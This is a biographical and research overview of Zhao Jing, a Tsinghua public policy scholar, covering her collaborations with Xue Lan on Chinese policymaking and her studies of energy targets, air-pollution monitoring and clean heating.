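# Zhao Jing (赵静), governance scholar at Tsinghua University: career and research

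## Education, posts at Tsinghua and work with Xue Lan

Zhao Jing (赵静) is a Chinese public policy scholar and associate professor at the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) of Tsinghua University in Beijing. She studies how the Chinese government makes policy, how cities and households respond to it, and how regulators handle industries too new to have settled rules. She has written on Chinese policymaking and AI regulation with Xue Lan (薛澜), a former dean of SPPM and one of China's most prominent specialists in AI governance.

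Zhao studies the policy process, which is the course of a public policy from the recognition of a problem through decision and execution to revision. Scholars of the policy process ask how a problem reached the government's attention, who bargained over the decision, and what officials did with it afterwards. Zhao has also published in the neighbouring field of policy evaluation, the study of whether a policy worked and at what cost.

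The other term is central-local relations, the division of power, targets and money between China's national government and its provinces, cities and counties. The national government sets many of the targets, but local governments do most of the work of meeting them and have their own budgets and priorities, so the same national policy can have quite different results in two cities. Zhao was already working on this in 2014, when she and two co-authors published an article on how local governments responded to national energy-saving policy.

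### Education

Before turning to public policy, Zhao earned a bachelor's degree in geographic information systems, the computer handling of maps and other spatial data, from Wuhan University's School of Resource and Environmental Sciences in 2009. She was a visitor in the political science department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011–2012 and received her doctorate in public management from SPPM in 2014. The dates come from *ZHAO Jing*, her profile at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (AIIG).

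A second profile, *JING ZHAO*, on the membership site of the International Society for Industrial Ecology (IS4IE), gives the same outline without the years. It otherwise differs only in listing a B.S. where the AIIG profile lists a B.A., and "Public Administration" where AIIG has "Public Management".

Zhao Jing is a common name, and she is especially easy to confuse with Jing Zhao, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. Both received doctorates from Tsinghua in 2014, studied for their first degrees in Wuhan, and spent a year of the doctorate at an American university. According to UIBE's *Jing Zhao*, the economist took the doctorate in economics, visited Berkeley in 2012–2013, and was seconded to the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, in 2017–2018. The economist also holds a part-time fellowship at a Tsinghua fiscal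 institute. Work on taxation is particularly easy to misattribute, because the Zhao Jing of SPPM has also published on tax compliance.

### Posts at SPPM, CIDEG and AIIG

As of June 2026, Zhao was an associate professor in the Institute of Politics and Policy at Tsinghua University's SPPM, according to the school's most recent known faculty list. The institute had sixteen people, nine of them associate professors.

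None of her profiles gives the year she was first appointed at SPPM or the year she was promoted. Tsinghua's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance (CIDEG) introduced her as an associate professor on 7 April 2020, when it posted an article she had written with Xue, *旧瓶新酒* ("New Wine in Old Bottles") (Zhao, Xue and Wang, 2020). She had therefore reached that rank within about six years of her doctorate.

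Zhao works at CIDEG, according to AIIG. The centre was founded on 27 September 2005, and Tsinghua made it an independent university-level research institute the following year. It studies industrial development, environmental governance and what it calls institutional transition, and it combines policy research with graduate teaching, on-the-job training and academic exchange. Toyota sponsors it, according to Tsinghua University's *Center for Industrial Developments and Environmental Governance* (2024). The centre's focus on industry and the environment closely matches Zhao's list of papers.

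Her title at CIDEG varies with the source:

- In April 2020 CIDEG called her 主任助理, literally "assistant to the director".
- AIIG's undated profile has "Assistant Director", which is a common English rendering of the same Chinese title.
- The society profile has "associate director". Zhao joined the society in April 2024, but the profile text itself carries no date.
- In April 2025 CIDEG's *part time research fellows* included her, with her SPPM post and no management title.

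These could be different names for one post, or her post may have changed. No source gives a date for such a change or describes what the post involves. The CIDEG list also includes some of her co-authors. Zhu Junming (朱俊明), who has written with her on household heating, is also a part-time fellow. So is Jia Kai (贾开) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who wrote with her and Xue on AI regulation.

AIIG, which Xue heads, has a narrower subject and a more international audience. It studies how countries might govern AI together, and much of its work is bringing people together. Its International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met at the University of Melbourne in November 2025. It has run a camp for young people with the United Nations Development Programme on AI and the UN's development goals. Tsinghua University has also opened a joint hub at AIIG with the United Nations University, the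 UN's research and teaching arm. AIIG publishes an annual overview of AI governance and academic papers on topics such as public attitudes to AI and how governments adopt it.

AIIG lists Zhao as a research fellow, separately from its leadership and "academic members". Her profile there mentions no project or duty attached to the fellowship, so it shows little more than affiliation. It gives her research interests as policy process theories and industrial policies, and doesn't mention AI. Tsinghua's institute for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals adds environmental governance, and the society profile adds "emerging economy regulation". Judging by her papers, that phrase more likely means the regulation of new industries than regulation in developing countries, which would be its usual meaning.

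### Xue Lan and the joint papers

Xue was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of SPPM between 2000 and 2018. He now heads AIIG and is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's college. He also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and sits on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration, according to the biographical note to his translated speech *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *Lan Xue*, a page on the advisory board of the journal Risk Sciences. His research covers science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance. In May 2026 he took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill about the risks of advanced AI, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. He co-chaired CIDEG's academic committee in 2020, so he and Zhao have links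 to three of the same Tsinghua institutions.

None of Zhao's profiles lists her doctoral supervisor. Xue may have supervised her, since he was among the school's leaders for the whole period between her first degree and her doctorate, and the two have since published together repeatedly. The only supervisor named for a Jing Zhao with a 2014 Tsinghua doctorate is Chong-En Bai, but he supervised a different Jing Zhao, the economist at UIBE. Her supervisor will remain unconfirmed until someone checks the dissertation.

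The papers give firmer evidence of the collaboration. Four are certainly joint work, and a fifth probably is:

- 2020: *旧瓶新酒*, on the causes of China's 2015 stock market crash. Zhao is the first author, Xue the second, and Wang Yuzhe (王宇哲), a researcher at a Tsinghua centre for public finance, the third.
- 2020: "Truncated decision-making and deliberative implementation", in the *Policy Studies Journal*, a model of how China decides and carries out policy. Xue is the first author and Zhao the corresponding author, the one who answers for the paper in correspondence.
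- 2021: "Health Benefits and Costs of Clean Heating Renovation", in *Environmental Science & Technology*, a study with fifteen authors. Zhao shares first authorship, and an older version of her publication list at Tsinghua University has an "Xue, L." in fourteenth place. This may well be Xue Lan, but a surname and an initial do not prove it.
- 2024: Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024), *人工智能敏捷治理实践* ("Agile AI Governance in Practice"), in the journal *中国行政管理* (Chinese Public Administration), on sorting AI risks into classes and matching policy tools to each.
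- 2024: Xue and Zhao (2024), *人工智能国际治理* ("International Governance of AI"), in *国际经济评论* (International Economic Review), on what makes AI hard to govern across borders.

The list may be incomplete, and the collaboration may have begun before 2020. Zhao's English publication page would not show joint articles in Chinese journals, and any others most likely date from 2010 to 2019. The same is true of any joint work with Chen Ling (陈玲), an SPPM professor with a Tsinghua doctorate. Chen belongs to the same institute as Zhao and is a part-time fellow at CIDEG.

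The two 2020 papers on this list concern how Chinese policy is made in general, one through theory and the other through a stock market case. By 2024 Xue and Zhao were writing about AI regulation. The institutions behind the work changed less than the topic did. Both AI papers list CIDEG, a centre set up for industry and the environment, among the authors' affiliations, and the one with Jia acknowledges funding from a Tsinghua–Toyota fund and the National Social Science Fund of China.

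Xue is the first author of three of the four papers that are certainly Zhao's, but this is little evidence of who had which idea, because customs for ordering names differ between fields and journals. The theories in these papers belong to both Xue and Zhao, and to Jia and Wang where they are co-authors. Xue also gives many speeches and interviews on AI under his own name, and these are not evidence of Zhao's views.

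### The English publication list

Zhao's list of English papers at Tsinghua University has twelve entries, one from 2014 and the other eleven from 2019 to 2025. She may have been publishing in Chinese between 2014 and 2019.

The largest group, with five papers, is about energy and the environment. It includes the 2014 article, the 2021 heating study, a 2022 paper on household heating and social status, a 2024 paper on the political cost of environmental regulation, and a 2025 paper in *Nature Cities* on national pollution monitoring and local enforcement. Three papers are about how citizens respond to government: their assessment of its actions in the COVID-19 outbreak, their support for policies, and their payment of taxes. Two are about the influence of Chinese think tanks on new media. The remaining two are the *Policy Studies Journal* model and a 2024 article on what courts contribute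 to policy for emerging industries, whose technology, risks and markets are still uncertain when government must decide how to regulate them.

The papers vary in method as well as subject. The tax paper reports a field experiment, in which researchers change something in a real setting and compare the results. The paper on policy support is also experimental. The 2021 heating study is an integrated assessment that weighs health benefits against costs. One of the think-tank papers uses large-scale media data. The stock market article uses a case study and process tracing, which means following a sequence of decisions to work out which one led to which outcome.

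Eight of the twelve papers include at least one of three recurring co-authors. Zhu Xufeng (朱旭峰), who was dean of SPPM in June 2026, is on four, including both think-tank papers. Yang Wenhui is on three, each time as first author with Zhao as corresponding author. Zhu Junming is on two, including the *Nature Cities* paper, which Zhu Xufeng also co-wrote. Xue is on one English paper and probably a second, fewer than his place in her career might suggest.

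Zhao is first author, joint first author or corresponding author on ten of the twelve papers on the list. She wrote none of the twelve alone, so no English article's argument can be attributed solely to her.

None of the twelve titles mentions AI. The closest is the article on courts and emerging industries, which she wrote with Chen Tianhao and Xu Wei. From this list alone, she would appear to specialize in environmental policy and public opinion, with some work on think tanks. She wrote her two known papers on AI governance with Xue, both for Chinese journals.

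## How Chinese policy is decided and carried out

In *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation*, their most general account of Chinese policymaking, Xue and Zhao (2018) argue that leaders under pressure decide first and leave the bargaining until afterwards. They call the shortened decision stage "truncated decision-making" and the bargaining and adjustment that officials do while carrying out the decision "deliberative implementation". The paper appeared online in 2018, when Zhao was still an assistant professor, and in print in 2020.

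Zhao and Xue were writing together by 2010, when they published an article with Chen Ling on consensus-building in Chinese policymaking. In 2013 the same three wrote about the behaviour of local governments. Xue and Zhao published a Chinese version of the model in 2017, a year before the English one.

### Why time is in the model

Xue and Zhao study how officials divide limited time among the stages of the policy process. Most theories of that process explain little about how long anything takes. The stage model puts the steps in order but doesn't specify how long each lasts. The multiple streams model focuses on the moments when a problem, a ready solution and political will happen to coincide. Xue and Zhao think speed is the most distinctive feature of China's recent development, and that theories of Chinese policy have not explained it.

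Part of their explanation is accountability. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China began to hold officials responsible for crises much more strictly. An official facing a disaster ought to consult the people affected, but may be removed from office if that takes too long. Citizens have also become more willing to bypass local officials and appeal to higher levels of government, and no rival party can take over and absorb the blame. The pressure therefore falls on provincial or national leaders, who usually know the least about local conditions.

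### What leaders skip and what they leave for later

In the textbook sequence, a government defines a problem, puts it on the agenda, develops possible policies, weighs the trade-offs and decides. Under truncated decision-making, it goes straight from the agenda to the decision. It does not compare alternatives, weigh costs against benefits, or bargain with the affected groups or the officials who will carry out the policy. Leaders announce a direction, sometimes with a target they cannot be sure of meeting, and leave most of the details open. They then use binding targets and orders to push lower-level governments to deliver.

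The bargaining comes back during implementation. By then the direction is politically fixed, so firms, residents and local officials argue over the details. Local governments run these negotiations and also have a stake in them, because they answer to the level of government above but depend on local firms for revenue and want to avoid unrest. The same policy can therefore turn out quite differently from place to place.

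In the cases Xue and Zhao describe, the variation comes from hasty decision-making at the top. This differs from China's policy experiments, in which the government often plans several options in advance to compare them. It also differs from an emergency response, where the only aim is to stop the crisis and execution is almost automatic.

### The Shanxi coal mines

Their main case is Shanxi, a northern province that produced about a third of China's coal. Coal prices tripled between 1999 and 2007, and investors rushed in. Many mines had no licence, and owners subcontracted them so many times that it was hard to tell who was responsible for safety. Accidents killed dozens of people at a time, and national media reported them widely. Between 2004 and 2009 four governors in a row responded with a reform of mine ownership, as Xue and Zhao describe:

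| Governor | Accident | Decision | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang Baoshun | Xi County, April 2004, 36 deaths | Document No. 20 (2005): mine owners pay for their coal and get clear legal rights | Several provincial departments, some local governments, pilot counties |
| Yu Youjun | Ningwu County, July 2005, 36 deaths | Document No. 247 (2005): more private investment | A leading group and the lead departments |
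| Meng Xuenong | Hongtong County, December 2007, 105 deaths | Document No. 23 (September 2008): state firms buy up small mines | Four officials, including the governor |
| Wang Jun | Tunlan mine, February 2009, 78 deaths | Document No. 10 (April 2009): fewer and larger mines | Mostly the governor alone |

According to the paper, these decisions took fifteen, eight, seven and two months. The eight-month figure is odd because Document No. 247 came out about a month after Yu took office, but the group of people consulted clearly shrank.

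The first two governors assumed that an owner with secure rights would invest in safety, but the last two assumed that large state firms would be safer and easier to control. The province therefore reversed its policy within about three years. Xue and Zhao attribute the reversal partly to the governors' careers. Yu came from Guangdong, where market reform had gone furthest, while Meng and Wang had worked in Beijing and in central government.

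The reversal began at the site of the Hongtong accident, where Meng discussed a new plan with the relevant agencies. Document No. 23, issued nine months later, named six provincial state firms as the main buyers and set a target of cutting the number of mines from 2,840 to 1,500. That same month, a dam collapse killed 254 people, and Meng lost the governorship over it before the plan could start. The central government replaced him with Wang, the head of its work-safety agency.

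After the Tunlan accident, Wang took up Meng's plan. In March 2009 reporters questioned the Shanxi delegation at the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and Wang promised to close another 500 mines. A month later, Document No. 10 lowered the target to 1,000 mines and raised the minimum capacity from 300,000 to 900,000 tons a year. The six state firms were to hold 75 percent of the province's capacity.

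These targets were precise, but the province had not settled who would buy which mine. The county governments decided that, and those in the main coal counties got over 70 percent of their revenue from coal. Counties with large local mines backed them as buyers to keep the profits in the county. Counties with many small publicly owned mines brought in several outside buyers to compete. Counties with neither handed their mines to one of the six state firms and negotiated a share of the profits.

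The six firms wanted only the good mines, although the province required each of them to take over more than a hundred. Counties therefore sold good and bad mines together as a package, which local officials called "forced marriage". When small owners resisted, counties brought in the police, the courts or the Party's disciplinary inspectors, since almost every small mine had a history of illegal production. The word "deliberative" understates this coercion. The official compensation was about 1.5 times the fee the owners had originally paid, but coal prices and the black-market price of mines had risen several times over, so small owners probably bore much of the cost.

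By the end of 2012 Shanxi had 1,053 mines, close to the target. But the six state firms held only 44.59 percent of capacity, far below the 75 percent target. Their share was 70.3 percent in the Datong area and 23.2 percent in Lvliang. The province had negotiated with the counties over what each would contribute and accepted the variation. This fits the model, in which results lead to revision when local governments adjust targets that turn out to be unreasonable and the level above lets them. Shanxi also had a much rougher kind of revision, when another disaster led a new governor to throw out the previous policy.

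The evidence that the mergers made mines safer is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that Shanxi's deaths per million tons of coal fell from 2.81 in 2005 to 0.036 in 2014, but its own table gives 0.905 for 2005 and shows that the rate had already fallen to 0.423 by 2008, before the mergers got going. Tougher inspection by two new national safety agencies, which began in 2003, may explain some of the fall. The paper also does not compare Shanxi with a province that left its small mines alone.

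Xue and Zhao have better evidence on the decisions themselves. Between 2010 and 2013 they interviewed 27 officials and representatives of ten mine owners, and collected internal government documents. They could not interview the governors, so they reconstructed the key meetings with the help of other people who had attended. They chose Shanxi partly because it was an extreme case, which makes the pattern easy to see but gives little indication of how common it is. They insist that public pressure, not the rapid turnover of governors, shortened the decision-making. Their effects are hard to separate in Shanxi because each new governor faced a new disaster almost immediately.

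### When the model works and what it costs

According to Xue and Zhao, the outcome depends on how good the quick decision was and how hard it is to apply. It also depends on whether local governments can negotiate with the people affected, and whether the government above them can check what they do. Such checks were fairly easy in Shanxi because mines are easy to count and cannot move.

They acknowledge that this pattern has drawbacks. A hasty decision may be wrong because nobody tested it against evidence. The bargaining that follows can limit the damage from bad policies, but it can also greatly weaken good ones, and at worst the policy becomes an empty promise. They do not regard the pattern as a substitute for political reform, which they think China needs so that affected groups have a formal part in making policy.

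### The 2015 stock market crash

Shanxi's counties had more than three years to work out the details of the mergers, but financial markets move much faster. Chinese share prices rose about 150 percent in the year before 12 June 2015, and mainland shares in Shanghai then lost a third of their value within a month, according to *Understanding the Causes of China's Stock Market Crash in 2015* (Zeng, Huang and Hueng, 2017).

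In *旧瓶新酒* ("New Wine in Old Bottles"), Zhao, Xue and Wang argue that one of the important causes of the crash was a policy mechanism that did not suit capital markets. A policy mechanism is the way a government organises decisions and their execution, and they argue that it has to suit the field it is used in. In their account, reformers paid too little attention to what was different about capital markets and kept working as they would in a traditional administrative field, which distorted implementation.

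Comparing this with the Shanxi case suggests a limit to deciding fast and adjusting later, though this is an inference that the article does not state. County officials in Shanxi could bargain with a known set of mine owners and correct mistakes over several years. Investors can react to an announcement within minutes, and there is no local government to broker a compromise between them and the regulator. They may already have lost their money by the time officials notice a mistake.

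The main rival explanation is borrowed money. Qian, in *The 2015 Stock Panic of China*, argues that regulators failed to check borrowing early in the boom, then cracked down so late and so forcefully that they tipped the market into a crash. A 10 percent limit on daily price moves and companies' decisions to suspend trading in their own shares made it harder for investors to sell. Qian's account is compatible with the mismatch argument, since officials used to giving orders might be expected to crack down abruptly. But regulators in long-established market economies have also let credit booms run too far, as in the United States before 1929, so acting late is not good evidence of administrative habits.

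Others blame the government's aims. Huang (2015), in *Learning from China's Equity Bubble*, attributes the overheating to state efforts to shore up confidence in the markets. The Jamestown Foundation's *Stock Market Crash Reveals Serious Flaws in the Xi Administration's Economic Policies* describes a push to move household savings into shares while economic growth was weak. Large shareholders sold 360 billion yuan of stock in the first five months of 2015, compared with 190 billion in all of 2014. If the mistake was using the stock market to prop up the economy, a better policy mechanism might not have helped much.

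*The hybrid regulatory regime in turbulent times* (Li, Zheng and Liu, 2022) describes a stock market whose governance had already shifted away from administrative hierarchies towards a mixture of state and market control, which makes the "old bottle" less obvious. Both accounts could be right if the institutions had changed faster than officials' habits, but the argument then depends on which decisions still followed the old pattern. The mismatch seems a more convincing explanation for the government's poor handling of the boom than for the boom itself.

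### Think tanks on social media

Leaders who decide in a hurry can also ignore expert advice. Zhao has studied how experts use social media to seek public attention. In *Spreading expertise*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) used Facebook and Twitter data on 207 prominent think tanks in 62 countries or regions. They built one measure from each account's "network centrality", or how well connected it is to other accounts, and another from the "ripple effect" of social media citations.

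They concluded that think tanks had become "digital advocators", which use online marketing skills to spread their expertise and values and become more visible. Both measures capture attention, so they cannot show whether any government changed a policy as a result. Because China blocks both platforms, the data also provide little evidence of how Chinese think tanks reach readers at home.

### How other scholars have used and questioned the model

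Xu Jianniu and Shi Gaojian (2021) applied the model in detail to rural land reform in *相机执行* ("Contingent Implementation"). In 2015 the central government chose 33 counties and districts to test new rules on taking land from villages, letting villages put commercial land on the market themselves, and managing housing plots. Xu and Shi compared two of them. Local officials readily carried out the housing-plot reform, which freed up land for development, but were slow to make changes to land-taking that threatened their revenue. One county had put 151 village plots on the market by the end of 2017. The other put out two in three years, and an official there compared them to bonsai, grown for show because the task was political.

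Xu and Shi agree that the reform followed Xue and Zhao's pattern. The centre set out principles, local governments filled in the details, and the ministry later adjusted its aims to fit what they had done. But they think the same flexibility lets local officials distort policy in their own interest. Villagers had little say, and some voted by show of hands on proposals they did not understand. This is a serious problem for the "deliberative" half of the model, because local bargaining corrects mistakes only if the people who would notice them can take part. Xue and Zhao have published no known reply, although they concede part of the point by calling for formal participation.

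*Top-level Design for Supremacy* (He, 2020) independently reaches a similar view. Leaders give vague instructions, and ministries and local governments then make what Chinese officials call a "second-time decision", which gives them a chance to obstruct reform. *How can the Retardance of "Non-progressive" Policy Implementation be Solved?* (Wan and Lin, 2024) uses a closely related framework, pairing ambiguous decisions with negotiated implementation, to explain why a national policy on homework and private tutoring stalled in some of the 20 counties and districts studied. It is unclear whether Wan and Lin took the idea from Xue and Zhao.

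Other research raises doubts about how often Chinese decisions are fast. Kong finds that decision-making on energy policy has become more consultative and more prone to deadlock. *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, a study of four national policies, supports Xue and Zhao on the power of media pressure but finds that change is slow when parts of the state resist. In Shanxi, a governor was deciding for one province, and few people could block the decision. The model may fit that situation better than national policy, where more ministries have a say.

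Centralization under Xi Jinping may also explain short decisions. In *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reports that Xi has moved decisions from government bodies into Party organs and away from the more consultative style of earlier leaders. If the commission is right, leaders may now skip consultation because they have the power to, even when they have time for it. Xue and Zhao's Shanxi case ends in 2012, just as Xi came to power, so it cannot show whether local officials still have as much room to bargain.

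## How central policy works out in cities and households

Zhao's empirical papers examine how national policies affect local governments and households. The earliest, *China's Energy Reduction Policy System* (Wang, Zhao and Chi, 2014), covers a reversal in China's energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of GDP. Intensity fell by an average of 5 percent a year between 1980 and 2002, then rose by 10.7 percent during 2003–2005 as cities grew and steel, cement and aluminium producers expanded to supply a construction boom. The paper links the reversal to how the state judged local officials. GDP growth counted most, so local governments had good reason to invest in showpiece projects but little reason to save energy.

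In 2006 the central government changed the incentives. Its new five-year plan divided the main targets into "anticipative" ones, which stated expectations, and "obligatory" ones, which lower governments were required to meet. One obligatory target was to cut energy intensity by 20 percent by 2010. The centre gave each province its own target, published each province's progress, and made energy saving part of officials' performance appraisals.

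A 20 percent cut over five years is about 4.4 percent a year, so meeting the target meant returning to slightly below China's average pace before 2003, though from a bad starting point. The target did not limit total energy use. If a province's economy grew by 10 percent a year and its energy intensity fell by 20 percent over the five years, it would still use almost 30 percent more energy by the end.

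Wang, Zhao and Chi collected provincial economic and energy data to see how the provinces responded. The provinces began with very different attitudes to the target but ended with similar results, which the paper attributes to the central government's credible commitment to the system. A province's initial energy intensity still strongly constrained what it could achieve. The provinces reached these results in different ways, which the paper calls "ceremonial implementation", "efficiency-oriented efforts" and "effectiveness-focused efforts". Ceremonial implementation is worrying because it suggests that some of the activity was for show.

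Every province got a target at about the same time, so there is no province without one to use for comparison. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the targets from that of other changes, such as the global financial crisis in the middle of the plan. The paper is therefore better evidence of how provinces differed in their responses than of how much energy the system saved.

Wang and Zhao were both doctoral students at SPPM when the paper came out. It contains much of what Zhao and Xue later called deliberative implementation, with a firm target set from above and much variation at lower levels.

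### National air monitoring

A target works only if the government that sets it can check the results, which was difficult for air pollution until the early 2010s. China first regulated PM2.5, the fine particles that do the most damage to health, in a 2012 air quality standard. The rules required cities to report hourly concentrations of six pollutants, including PM2.5, in real time by January 2013. Provincial capitals and some cities in richer regions were among the first to do so. The number of monitoring stations rose from 670 in 2012 to 945 at the end of 2013, according to *Population Exposure to Ambient PM2.5 at the Subdistrict Level in China*. *Large-scale transport of PM2.5 in the lower troposphere during winter cold surges* reports 1,665 stations in 366 cities by 2015.

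In *National environmental monitoring and local enforcement strategies* (2025), published in *Nature Cities*, Zhao, Tang Yiqi, Zhu Xufeng and Zhu Junming study how national monitoring affects local enforcement. The national government can install monitors, but local governments enforce the rules. They can use their inspectors to clean up the whole city or concentrate on places where a monitor will detect the improvement.

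The second option is tempting because the monitors cover so little ground. Cities in the sample used by *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* had about four stations each on average. Circles with a 3 km radius around four stations have a combined area of about 113 square kilometres, while a Chinese prefecture-level city usually covers thousands. The government judges a city's progress by averaging the readings from its stations, so a mayor can improve the average by cleaning up a small part of the city.

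Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, tested whether cities did this. They used the government's automation of its stations in three waves, in 2012, 2013 and 2014, which left local officials with almost no way to alter the data directly. For the air between stations, they used satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 for small squares of land across all of China from 2008 to 2017.

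The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places affected by a policy with the change over the same period in unaffected places. For example, if pollution falls by 10 percent near the monitors and by 7 percent farther away, the estimated effect is a reduction of about 3 percent. The method assumes that pollution in the two areas would have followed parallel trends without the policy. This assumption is more plausible because the trends were similar before automation.

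After automation, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas. The effect shrank steadily with distance and approached zero beyond 120 km. For cities as a whole, the estimated reduction was small and not statistically significant.

Local governments were surprisingly open about targeting the areas near monitors. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary of the study for policymakers, Yang, Lin and colleagues describe 121 official documents from 72 cities that mention specific measures near monitors, such as limiting coal use and traffic or suppressing dust. Satellite data on heat sources are consistent with such measures. The probability of detecting industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor fell by 10.1 percent relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near the monitors also rose, which would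 fit officials spraying water to suppress dust.

The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system, in cities whose leader had a better than usual chance of promotion, and in cities with a pollution target to meet. This suggests that some officials who could no longer change the numbers cleaned the air around the monitors instead. Stronger pressure from above made the problem worse, but it was less severe in provinces where citizens were more involved in environmental issues.

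Targeted cleaning causes two further problems. It makes the monitors less representative of the city, so the national government may reward officials for improvements in air that most residents don't breathe. Since monitors tend to be in richer and more urban areas, the benefits also go disproportionately to people who are already better off. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the stations' readings against satellite data, mobile monitors and reports from the public.

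### What the monitoring studies can and cannot show

The 3.2 percent figure comes from Yang and colleagues, not from Zhao's paper. It measures the gap in pollution between areas near the monitors and other areas of the same city. Comparing areas within a city removes anything that affects the whole city at once, such as an economic slump, but it also removes any citywide benefit of monitoring. The gap alone also cannot show whether the air became cleaner near the monitors or dirtier elsewhere. Factories might have moved their production out of range, for instance. The citywide estimate is somewhat reassuring because it gives no sign that pollution increased overall.

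In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion about monitoring. They used the central government's criteria for assigning monitors and data on where local enforcement took place. Monitoring led to more and better-targeted enforcement against local firms, and total pollution fell. As in the other study, officials with performance incentives drove the effects, but here those incentives helped. The effects were stronger where officials had little scope to manipulate data.

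The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Axbard and Deng estimate the effect of monitoring, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of automating the stations. A statistically insignificant citywide estimate also does not rule out a modest improvement. Monitoring could well have reduced pollution overall while encouraging officials to concentrate their efforts near the monitors.

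Enforcement, the subject of the *Nature Cities* paper, is worth studying separately from pollution. Satellite data can show that the air improved more in one place than another, but not which decisions by local officials produced the difference. Enforcement data can reveal much more about those decisions, though an increase in inspections or fines does not prove that the air got cleaner.

### Clean heating in Linfen

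Much of northern China's winter smoke came from household stoves, which no local agency could inspect one by one. Since 2017 the government has run one of the world's largest campaigns to replace coal and other solid fuels in home heating, mostly with electricity and natural gas. By the end of 2024 more than 40 million rural households in northern China had switched, according to a government white paper cited in China Daily's *clean heating rate sees marked rise in rural areas*. That brought the share of rural heating classed as clean to 83 percent, up nearly 20 points from 2020.

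In *Health Benefits and Costs of Clean Heating Renovation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether the clean heating campaign was worth its cost in Linfen, a city in Shanxi. They surveyed households on their energy use and measured people's exposure to PM2.5. They then simulated how the change in emissions affected air quality across the city, estimated how many early deaths the cleaner air would prevent, and put a monetary value on the health benefits.

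The renovation cut the share of solid fuels in heating energy from 96 to 6 percent. Although the programme targeted heating, households also used 70 percent less solid fuel for cooking. Outdoor PM2.5 fell by an average of 2.4 micrograms per cubic metre, ranging from 0.5 to 5 across the city. People's total exposure fell by more, 4.2 micrograms, presumably because they had also been breathing smoke from their own stoves.

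The health results depend heavily on the method used to turn exposure into deaths, so the paper gives two sets of estimates, with uncertainty ranges in brackets:

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early deaths avoided each year | 162 (125–225) | 328 (254–457) |
| Value of health benefits per yuan of cost | 1.51 yuan (0.73–2.59) | 3.06 yuan (1.49–5.23) |

On the lower estimate, each yuan spent brings about 1.5 yuan in health benefits. Both the deaths avoided and the benefits are twice as large on the higher estimate, so nearly all of the difference between the two benefit-to-cost ratios comes from the number of deaths avoided.

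Dividing the number of deaths prevented by the benefit-cost ratio gives a rough break-even point of about 107 deaths a year in both columns. If the renovation prevents more than that, its health benefits exceed its costs at the study's central values. Even the bottom of the lower range, 125 deaths, is above this point, yet the bottom of the corresponding range for the ratio is 0.73, a loss. Important uncertainty must therefore also come from the monetary figures, such as the value placed on avoiding a death or the cost of the renovation.

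The case for the programme in Linfen looks good, though not certain. The ratios count only health benefits, so any climate benefit would be additional, and the study projects that the ratio would remain high if the city extended the renovation. However, the deaths are estimates from a model, since nobody can observe which people would have died, and Linfen is only one city.

### Who pays for clean heating

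Some households can fare badly even in a city with a favourable ratio. In Linfen, poorer households and those with more polluted air gained more in health, but their expenses also rose more. Zhao and her co-authors conclude that the government needs to design its subsidies more carefully to protect people on low incomes.

Other research suggests that this problem extends well beyond Linfen. *Who suffers from energy poverty in the household energy transition?* (2023), based on a large household survey in northern China, reports that heating costs became a much heavier burden for families in the programme, even with large subsidies. The burden may grow as some places cut those subsidies. KeAi's *Distributed Solar and Carbon Trading Enable More Affordable and Equitable Clean Heating* (2026) describes a study, covering 25,187 villages and communities in and around Beijing and Tianjin, of whether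 rural families can still afford clean heating when support shrinks. Its title indicates that it favours local solar power and carbon trading as ways to reduce the burden.

In *Household energy transition and social status*, Zhao, Wang and Zhu (2022) used difference-in-differences to study how clean heating renovations affected people's view of their own social status. People in northern China rated their status substantially higher immediately after the renovations. The increase came from better health and a sense of having a higher income. People in the same areas whose own homes had not been renovated also rated their status higher.

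The study measures perceptions, so households can feel that they have a higher income even though their heating bills have risen. A family might take a modern heating system as a sign that it is moving up, or notice the subsidy before the bills. This is speculation, but it would also help explain why the gain diminished in the long term. The paper nonetheless describes the transition as "sustainable and inclusive". The benefit to neighbours supports calling it inclusive, but a gain in status that fades is weak evidence that the transition is sustainable.

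Because neighbours also benefit from a renovation, comparing renovated homes with unrenovated ones in the same village would make its effect look too small. Comparing whole areas avoids most of this problem, but the areas then have to be alike in other ways.

### How the public reacts

*Blue sky, cold heart* (2024), by Yang Wenhui and Zhao, examines the political effects of a clean energy regulation from China's campaign against air pollution. The regulation significantly reduced pollutants within a short time, but people exposed to it became less supportive of local government and less trusting of its officials. Strict regulation damaged local trust when it was expensive for residents and gave them little opportunity to take part in the policy.

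Xue and Zhao's model would predict these conditions. If leaders set a target quickly and local officials have to meet it, residents may first hear about the policy when someone comes to remove the stove. The local officials then take the blame for a decision made above them. However, the finding concerns trust in local government and does not show that trust in the national government also fell. Some people in China may also be reluctant to criticise officials in surveys about political trust, so the answers may understate resentment.

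In *Institutions, interests, and policy support* (2022, in print 2023), Yang and Zhao looked for ways to avoid this loss of support. They ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people judge imaginary policies whose features the researchers vary to estimate how much each one matters. People were more willing to support a costly policy when the government published information promptly, and when it responded to citizens' views and used them in designing the policy. Subsidies also increased support, in both the short and long run.

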